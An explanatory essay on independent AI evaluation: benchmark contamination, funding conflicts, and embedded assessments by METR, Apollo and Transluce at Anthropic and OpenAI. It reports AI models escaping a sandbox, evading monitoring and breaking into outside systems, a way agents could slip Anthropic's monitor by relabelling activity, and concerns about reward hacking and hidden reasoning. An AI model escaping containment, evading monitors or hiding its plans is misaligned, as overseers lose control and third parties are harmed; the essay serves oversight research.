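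A holdout set can reveal whether a developer has trained on the questions it received. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has solutions to 237 of the original 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI had held back. Cheating would produce a gap in this direction, but the standard error is about 7.5 points, so the ten-point gap would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. Even if the 290 problems were split equally, the gap would have to exceed about 11 points. OpenAI also had the wording of all 290 problems, so this comparison can detect use of the solutions OpenAI has, but not training on solutions that someone else worked out.

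On Tier 4, OpenAI had neither the problems nor the solutions for the holdout. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that it didn't. With so few problems, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern, with 18% and 50%. These results give no sign of cheating, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage from OpenAI's access to the others. A better check would compare OpenAI's models with other developers' models on the same two sets. If Claude and Gemini also did 30 points better on the holdout, the difference in difficulty would explain the gap, and an OpenAI model that did only 10 points better would look suspicious.

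**A confidential outside audit** is the most direct way to find errors, and it needn't cover the whole test. In a random sample of 30 problems, an auditor would expect about three faulty ones if the true rate were 10% and about 13 if it were 42%, so a small audit could have shown that Epoch AI's cautious assumption was far too low. The auditor would have to be good enough to spot subtle mistakes, which the earlier reviewers evidently weren't, and would need several hours or more for each problem. Epoch AI would also need OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers that OpenAI commissioned, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains.

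**A cryptographic commitment** would prevent quiet changes. Before testing any models, the evaluator runs each question and its answer, with a long random string, through a hash function and publishes the resulting short code. The code doesn't reveal the original text, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. If the evaluator later releases a question with its answer and random string, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nothing has changed. Because each question has its own code, the evaluator can release a disputed question without exposing the rest. If Epoch AI had done this as it completed each part of FrontierMath, it could now release the 12 problems it removed, with OpenAI's permission where necessary, and prove that they were the originals. The method would not have revealed that those problems were faulty.

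Publishing a test's questions after it is retired gives outsiders nearly everything that supporters of openness want, but only after the scores have stopped influencing decisions. The best scores on FrontierMath are near 90%, so it may soon be ready to be retired and published. Even after retirement, publishing a test would make new models' scores on it less trustworthy, which matters because Epoch AI uses old tests to connect early models to later ones in its index.

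An outside audit of a random sample of questions, with a promise to release everything later, would address FrontierMath's main weakness at a reasonable cost. The audit would catch many errors while the test still mattered, and the promise would give the evaluator a reason to be careful from the start, because outsiders would eventually see every question.

### Public questions that nobody has answered

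Epoch AI has avoided the dilemma in one part of mathematics. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 public problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when the project selected them. Models can memorise the questions without learning the answers, because no answers exist yet. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, so the evaluator needs no secret answer key. Anyone can run the same check on a published proof.

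Translating a problem into Lean can still introduce errors, and a model might then prove a slightly different statement from the one intended. Fifty of the translations came from an existing Google project, and Epoch AI had AI systems write the other 18. Epoch AI acknowledged that its staff are not Lean experts and that mistakes may remain, but here outsiders can read every statement and point out any they find.

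In the official runs, a model gets one try at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI checked the training cutoffs of the models it had tested, and the latest published one was June 2026, before the first of those solutions appeared. Models trained on later data may have seen the solutions, so each solved problem will eventually lose its value as a test.

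## The case for testing models from outside, without the developer's help

Good test questions are of little use if the developer gives the evaluator a better model than its customers get. A developer that knows who is testing can run the evaluator's requests on faster machines, at higher numerical precision, or on a different version of the model. An evaluator that relies on early access, free credits or consulting fees from the developer could lose them after an unflattering result, so it may soften its conclusions even if the developer makes no threats.

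An evaluator that opens an ordinary account, pays the list price and publishes when it likes avoids most of the problems of relying on the developer. The developer doesn't know which requests to treat specially and has no favours to withdraw. The results also describe the product people can buy, including its safeguards, bugs and length limits. Anyone who doubts the results can repeat the test on the same terms, which is impossible when the evaluator used a private version of the model.

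### Mystery shoppers

Artificial Analysis follows part of this approach. It accepts early access from developers, but it also tests their models' speed and intelligence through accounts they can't trace to it, which it registers outside its own web domain. Micah Hill-Smith, one of its founders, calls this the "mystery shopper policy" in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview. The company tells developers about the practice, and Hill-Smith said that none had objected, since each wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results. Artificial Analysis lists the podcast's host, Shawn Wang, among its backers, so this was a friendly interview.

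For its speed tests, Artificial Analysis uses a mix of anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and access keys that providers supply for benchmarking, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. If the main tests of a service don't use an anonymous account, the company opens one to check for manipulation.

Artificial Analysis's terms forbid companies that host models from identifying its traffic and treating it differently, sending it to reserved machines, or serving a model that differs from the advertised one. Hosts also may not process its requests in unusually small batches, which would make each one faster. Artificial Analysis can remove a host that breaks these rules from its leaderboards and publicise what happened.

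A second account is good at exposing special treatment on speed, which the company measures every six hours, but small differences in ability are harder to detect. If a model scores about 60% on 1,000 questions through each of two accounts, a gap of more than about 4 points would be needed to rule out luck. Running the whole index twice can reveal smaller differences, but the company has to pay for every test twice. Hill-Smith said the company aims for a margin of error of no more than 1 point on its index, in which case two full runs would have to differ by about 1.4 points to rule out luck.

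Even if an evaluator uses an anonymous account, a developer could recognise a public benchmark from its questions, much as Volkswagen's engine software detected the conditions of an emissions test without knowing who was running it. Private questions are harder to recognise, unless the evaluator has already sent them to the developer while testing an early version.

### Models anyone can download

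An outside evaluator can download an open-weights model and run it on machines the developer doesn't control, so the developer can't give the evaluator special treatment, change the model between runs, or see the questions. With a closed model, the evaluator can check for special treatment only by comparing the results from different accounts.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tests Chinese models without their developers' help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using the interface of Z.ai, the Beijing company that built it. One test was PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. Z.ai could not see the PortBench tasks, but CAISI had to send them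 to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services.

GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same on the public GPQA Diamond questions, at 91.4% and 90.9%, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. This could be because GLM-5.2's training data included the public questions, or because GLM-5.2 is weaker at the kind of programming PortBench tests.

An evaluator that hosts a model itself has to set it up properly, or the developer can fairly blame a poor score on the setup. The evaluator can follow the developer's instructions without the developer's cooperation. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends and a reduced-precision version that appears to match what Z.ai gives its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. On mathematics tests it also used a prompt Z.ai had published, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without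 it.

Evaluators can also use a downloaded copy to check other companies' services. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index that compares each host of an open model with a reference copy that Artificial Analysis runs itself, using setup commands it publishes. The index gives equal weight to tool use, scientific reasoning and recall of details from long documents. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool test, compared with 37% for the reference copy. That is 59% of the reference score, so a host that matched the reference in the other two areas would get about 86% overall. On GLM-5.2, the hosts with the strictest length limits got half the reference score or less in scientific reasoning.

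Evaluators learn less about the developer's own service when they host a model privately, because that service may add filters or use different settings. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's interface could produce different results, especially on safeguards.

CAISI also shows that an evaluator can be independent of a developer without being neutral. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains that President Trump signed an order in September 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. CAISI was renamed as a result. Its parent agency, NIST, lists its duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, including helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This gives it a reason to prefer results in which Chinese models trail American ones.

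CAISI partly guarded against this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the least flattering ones afterwards, though it could still have chosen tests on which it expected American models to do better. Anyone can also download the model and repeat the public tests, but PortBench is private, so outsiders have to trust CAISI's results on it.

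### Who pays the evaluators

Few evaluators are as financially distant from developers as the strict version of this argument requires.

| Evaluator | Main sources of money | Links to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Philanthropic grants | Paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI; some AI stocks |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private benchmarking | Sells private tests to companies that build AI |
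| Arena | A paid evaluation service and venture capital | Lead investors have also backed Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Scale AI | Data services | Meta owns a 49% non-voting stake |
| CAISI | The US government | Voluntary agreements with developers |

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. Its listed grants to Epoch AI since 2022 total $47.8 million. Philanthropic donors can also have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, was an early investor in Anthropic.

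Epoch AI also earns money from the companies it evaluates. Its *Work with our experts* offers model evaluations, custom benchmarks and an on-call service that answers clients' questions within 24 hours. Google DeepMind and xAI both bought model evaluations in 2025, and in 2026 Google DeepMind paid for a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. Epoch AI doesn't give prices for this work and may omit contracts worth less than $30,000, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its income comes from developers.

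Epoch AI has sensible rules for working with partners and clients, but it enforces them itself. Before accepting a partner, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the results will be public. It makes exceptions to the second condition, such as for confidential advice to governments. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients.

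Epoch AI's investments are harder to defend. It puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio, reasoning that any gains would give it more money in situations where its work matters most. This means an organisation that measures AI progress benefits financially if investors become more optimistic about AI, although a single benchmark score is unlikely to move those share prices much. Epoch AI doesn't name the stocks on its funding page, so readers can't use that page to check for specific conflicts.

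Artificial Analysis sells businesses a subscription to reports on questions such as whether to rent chips or pay someone else to run a model. It also runs private benchmarks for AI companies, though its founders told Latent Space that nobody pays to appear on the public site. Subscriptions probably give it a better incentive to be accurate, because businesses choosing a model lose money if the rankings are wrong, while a developer that buys a private benchmark may care more about its own rank than about accuracy. Artificial Analysis's backers include Adam D'Angelo, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who went to work on AI at Meta in 2025.

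Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, was making $30 million a year from its paid evaluation service in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the figure had reached $100 million. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, in a funding round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. Both firms have also invested in companies that Arena ranks. Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI.

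Scale invites developers to get in touch if they want a model added to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, but the page doesn't mention Meta's stake in Scale. Meta's Muse models hold the top three places on each of the crisis support, finance and law leaderboards. They may well deserve those places, but readers would benefit from knowing about the stake.

### What it costs to test a model

When Artificial Analysis started, its founders paid for the tests themselves, and all of their benchmarking cost hundreds of dollars. By September 2026, running GPT-6 Astra alone through the index cost $3,013. The true cost may be higher, because the founders said in January that their published figures assumed one attempt at each question, and the company repeats many tests to reduce the margin of error.

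Under its published methodology, Artificial Analysis scores about 6,250 attempts for each model in its current index, counting repeats. The model works as an agent in about a quarter of these attempts, and a single AA-Briefcase task can take up to 500 steps. The agentic attempts probably account for most of the cost, because each step may require the model to process much of its earlier work again.

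Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI include $600,000 for computing in July 2026. That would pay for about 200 runs of the Artificial Analysis index at Astra's price, but only about 23 runs at the $26,098 that ARC Prize spent testing Astra at its highest setting. A small university group could afford very few of either. This makes free credits from developers tempting, and even Artificial Analysis uses some accounts with credits. Refusing all help from developers would make an evaluator more independent, but it would mean testing fewer models, less often or with fewer repeats.

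### What a customer can't test

Even a well-funded evaluator can test only what a developer offers to customers, so if a model is dangerous, outsiders find out after people have started using it.

Developers may also announce an open-weights model before they release its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was a reasonable precaution, but during those weeks outsiders couldn't run their own copy of a model that its developer considered unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

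If a commercial model fails a hacking test, a tester with ordinary customer access may also be unable to tell whether the model lacked the skill or a safeguard blocked it. CAISI avoided this problem by measuring the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in versions unavailable to the public, with system-level safeguards switched off. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help, but it needed special access to the American models to compare them fairly with GLM-5.2.

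The comparison doesn't show which model would be most useful to a criminal with an ordinary account. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% without those safeguards and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. In a separate test on ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused to help. An attacker might get more from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses. The score without safeguards measures what a model could do if its safeguards failed, which an outsider with a customer's access can't measure reliably. Blocked questions matter much less for general benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis has found that they have no material effect on its index.

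Developers may also hide a model's reasoning. Artificial Analysis counts reasoning tokens "whether or not the API returns their text", so an evaluator can know that a model produced thousands of tokens without being able to read them. Without the text, it is harder to tell whether the model worked through the problem, reproduced a memorised answer or detected that it was being tested. Evaluators who run an open-weights model themselves can read all of its reasoning.

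Terms of service can stop a test altogether. They commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but safety researchers need to make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work. Automated systems may suspend the account of a researcher who tries. Suspension is more likely if the researcher is anonymous, because an unidentified person sending dangerous requests looks like an attacker.

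*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, they would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second promise is harder to keep because a developer has to distinguish researchers from criminals, and the developer shouldn't be able to approve only the researchers it likes. One solution the paper suggests is for universities or other independent organisations to vouch for researchers. If the developer learned only that an account belonged to an approved researcher, the tester could stay anonymous without being treated as an attacker.

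## The case for working inside the companies

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody with an ordinary customer account could have found the weakness beforehand, because customers have no access to the sandbox or the monitoring.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use this attack to argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators should work at the companies, usually in their offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. They wrote the paper for GovAI, an AI governance research group. Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. It has disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet during internal hacking tests and got into other organisations' systems. Meta reportedly had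 a similar incident in August.

### What a finished product can't show

Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. They do this before releasing the models to the public, and they never release some of them. An evaluator that starts work on launch day misses the whole period of internal use before release.

Outsiders also can't easily test the safeguards around these models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could in theory build a copy of its systems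 for outsiders to test remotely, but it would have to update the copy constantly, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that it matched the original.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that evaluators could learn more from *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at a task. If the reward is badly designed, the model can learn to exploit the scoring instead of doing the work. Early in training, it may write its plan openly in its reasoning. Later it may follow the same plan without writing it down, or describe it in harmless-sounding words, and a test of the final version would find nothing suspicious. An evaluator with checkpoints could see the behaviour become more common and then abruptly vanish, which would be a reason to ask whether training had removed it or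 hidden it.

There is some evidence for parts of this argument. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation 2% of the time early in one stage of training and over 20% later. This shows that relevant behaviour can change a lot during training. They also describe an experimental Anthropic model that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe problems in it. Standard tests can therefore miss a dangerous tendency. Neither case shows a model openly planning to misbehave and then learning to conceal it, which is what most worries Apollo.

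Some of this work can be done off site. Apollo itself points out that developers can offer checkpoints over an API, as they do finished models, and that evaluators can test them while training continues. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo's July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol already compared the model with pre-release checkpoints. The case for working on site is stronger for training data, monitoring code and conversations with staff, which companies are much less willing to share with outsiders.

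Working on site can also be safer for the company. Remote evaluators need passwords or keys, which thieves can steal. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, though it gave access only to public models. On site, a company can give evaluators its own laptops, log what they open and stop them from taking copies home. But visitors overhear things, and what they learn about training methods could be valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with a rival, similar to the year that some American bank examiners must wait before joining a bank they supervised.

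### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, made a broader version of this case in January. They argue that publishing more information can't give the public enough reason to trust AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by reading a company's private accounts and publishing a conclusion that investors can use. They propose that AI auditors check a developer's safety and security claims in the same way and examine the whole company, including its computers, security and decision-making.

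The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels for how thorough an audit is. At level 1, which it describes as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

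So for now, even an evaluator with a company laptop has to trust the company to some extent. A determined developer could hide the worst documents. But it would have to mislead several people who can compare logs with interviews and ask follow-up questions, which is harder than leaving a bad result out of a launch announcement.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion. A conclusion would lapse automatically if one of its assumptions stopped being true, such as when the company changed its monitoring or gave its agents new tools. Auditors would publish a summary or redacted version of their report, and the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full version.

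Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, were among the many people who wrote the paper. All three organizations have since agreed to work inside OpenAI, so they had a professional interest in the idea. They also had more experience of dealing with developers than almost anyone else.

### From pledges to agreements

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify its safety practices and examine its training as well as its finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise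 on 12 September, and the leaders of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. That is a much weaker commitment than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could keep it without letting any outsiders work inside the company.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require certain redactions. In his essay, Amodei limited these to material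 that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, and ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, starting on 12 August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR published the results on 5 November, a week after the work ended.

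OpenAI took longer. On 22 September it published four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a set task:

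- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models.
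- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. The details vary by agreement. The table compares METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic with the Apollo and Transluce pilots.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
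|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Benchmark scores and training metrics for unreleased models, other internal records and about 15 interviews | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | 12 August to 29 October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
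| Payment | None, but free tokens | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who approves publication | METR controls its conclusions; Anthropic can redact any non-public information | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
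| Whether readers can see that something is missing | METR can say that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The last row describes an improvement on earlier practice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and private information, then approved what METR could disclose. Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context from the report without marking each omission.

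Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing the refusals gives OpenAI a reason to refuse fewer requests.

However, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models weakens the main reason for working inside the companies. Transluce can examine models that outsiders can't reach, but it can't tell the public what it finds. It will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

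### Testing the company's own claims

Most evaluations described so far measure how well a model performs. Apollo will instead take four claims that OpenAI would need to be true and look for evidence against them. The claims concern *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them, they are:

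1. Training did not give the model a reason to attempt subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke the model do not produce subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The value of the second and third claims depends on the fourth. Suppose OpenAI reviews 10,000 internal sessions and finds no attempts. If its monitors catch 90% of attempts, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 3,000. If they catch only 10%, it could be as high as about 1 in 330. (With no detections in *n* sessions and a detection rate of *d*, the upper end of the usual 95% range is about 3/(*n* × *d*).) This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the model is no more likely to make them when it isn't being monitored, so the true rate could be higher.

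Of the four claims, an outsider can investigate only part of the second, by trying to provoke the released model. Checking the first requires training records, checking the third requires OpenAI's internal logs, and properly checking the fourth requires the monitoring system and the model's full reasoning. The method also makes a narrow assessment easier to interpret, since readers can see which claim each piece of evidence supports. Its weakness is that a serious problem could fall outside the four claims, which OpenAI and Apollo have settled on in advance.

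In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and treats it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo will need that right because it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep office gossip out of a safety report, but the rule also gives it some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

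### How the terms compare with what evaluators asked for

On 18 September, after the pledges and before the agreements, more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators. The letter lists five conditions, which are easier to compare with the agreements one at a time.

To keep its evaluators independent, a developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. Goodfire's independence is less clear. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire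 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its role at OpenAI looks more like technical help than an audit.

Companies should bring in more than one organisation and let evaluators publish their disagreements. OpenAI does well on the first point, having brought in four organisations, but their tasks barely overlap, so two of them will rarely judge the same evidence.

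**Transparency.** Redactions should be limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators should be able to speak to the board without going through management. Transluce can take concerns straight to the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's assessment. That right was much wider than the Forum's limit and also wider than Amodei's list, although METR had started the work before he published the list.

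**Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need to know that they won't be sued or lose their funding for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. METR has some financial protection because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. This condition covers only the evaluators, though employees of the developer who speak frankly to them may have more to lose.

Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity two months earlier, so he presumably judged that a limited pilot was better than none. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

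Charnock and colleagues divide the same subject into seven questions that an agreement has to settle: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms apply, what they publish, and whom they tell about serious problems.

Supporters of working inside the companies favour a continuous presence, as in American nuclear regulation, which places at least two resident inspectors at every plant. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but nobody knows how long the work will take until it has started. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they planned for two days and needed six. Even then they couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A team already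 in place would at least have known the systems.

A company that chooses when to invite evaluators may pick a time when it expects good results. Unannounced visits, common in food and drug inspections, would reduce that problem, but they are hard to arrange if every visitor needs vetting and a supervised room. With continuous access, there is no date to choose. But evaluators may grow too friendly with the people they see every day, so the paper suggests having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

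They recommend publishing a detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions and a public response from the developer to each main recommendation. They mention that an "exit clause" could attract nervous companies by letting them block the findings while admitting that a review took place. Under such a clause, though, the public would learn least about the worst results. They recommend guaranteeing that developers can't block publication, and Anthropic has agreed to something close to this by promising no veto. Apollo plans two reports in four months, which roughly matches the recommended pace, while Transluce plans one after its six-week pilot.

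Serious concerns should go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board. METR's March pilot apparently had no formal procedure for this. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but if it had refused, METR would have had no agreed next step.

Unlike nuclear inspectors, who have legal authority, every evaluator discussed here needs a company's permission to work inside it. Gyges argues that METR therefore can't be a real check on Anthropic, and adds that METR's team is too small and too close socially to the people it evaluates. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

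METR's conduct so far doesn't support the most pessimistic version of this argument. On 5 November it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of losing access would have had good reason to leave out the finding about the threshold. Gyges is right about authority, however, because METR can't make Anthropic act on the warnings it publishes.

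### OpenAI's promise and what it delivered

OpenAI's November announcement disappointed many safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might show what staff say to each other in private.

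OpenAI says in its defence that the assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. The point about standards has some merit, since nobody had run a programme like this at OpenAI before. But the Forum and GovAI had both published detailed proposals two months earlier, and Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a Forum standard that other evaluators had already started to use.

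Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention what Altman had promised on 12 September. OpenAI has probably done what it said it would under the accord, but it hasn't provided "employee-like access". Transluce's description of its access confirms this for at least one of the four assessors.

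The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had fired three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was backing away from embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood, the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR's November report describes his job and the dismissals but doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for them. It therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI punished staff for what they shared with METR, although Korbak's role raises that suspicion. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the firings as evidence that companies can't police themselves, but this is an opinion piece by someone who helps whistleblowers in the industry.

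Whatever the reasons for them, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. An evaluator learns most from staff who volunteer information nobody thought to ask for, and employees who have just seen a colleague with that role lose his job may decide to answer only what they are asked.

### What readers can check when the evidence is secret

METR's November assessment is the best available example of what the public gets from this kind of work. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

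METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The published part relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025 scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the estimate fell to 1.4.

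Readers can examine this reasoning, disagree with it, and compare it with the public record, where progress looks less dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that view much harder to defend, but nobody outside the company can rerun those tests.

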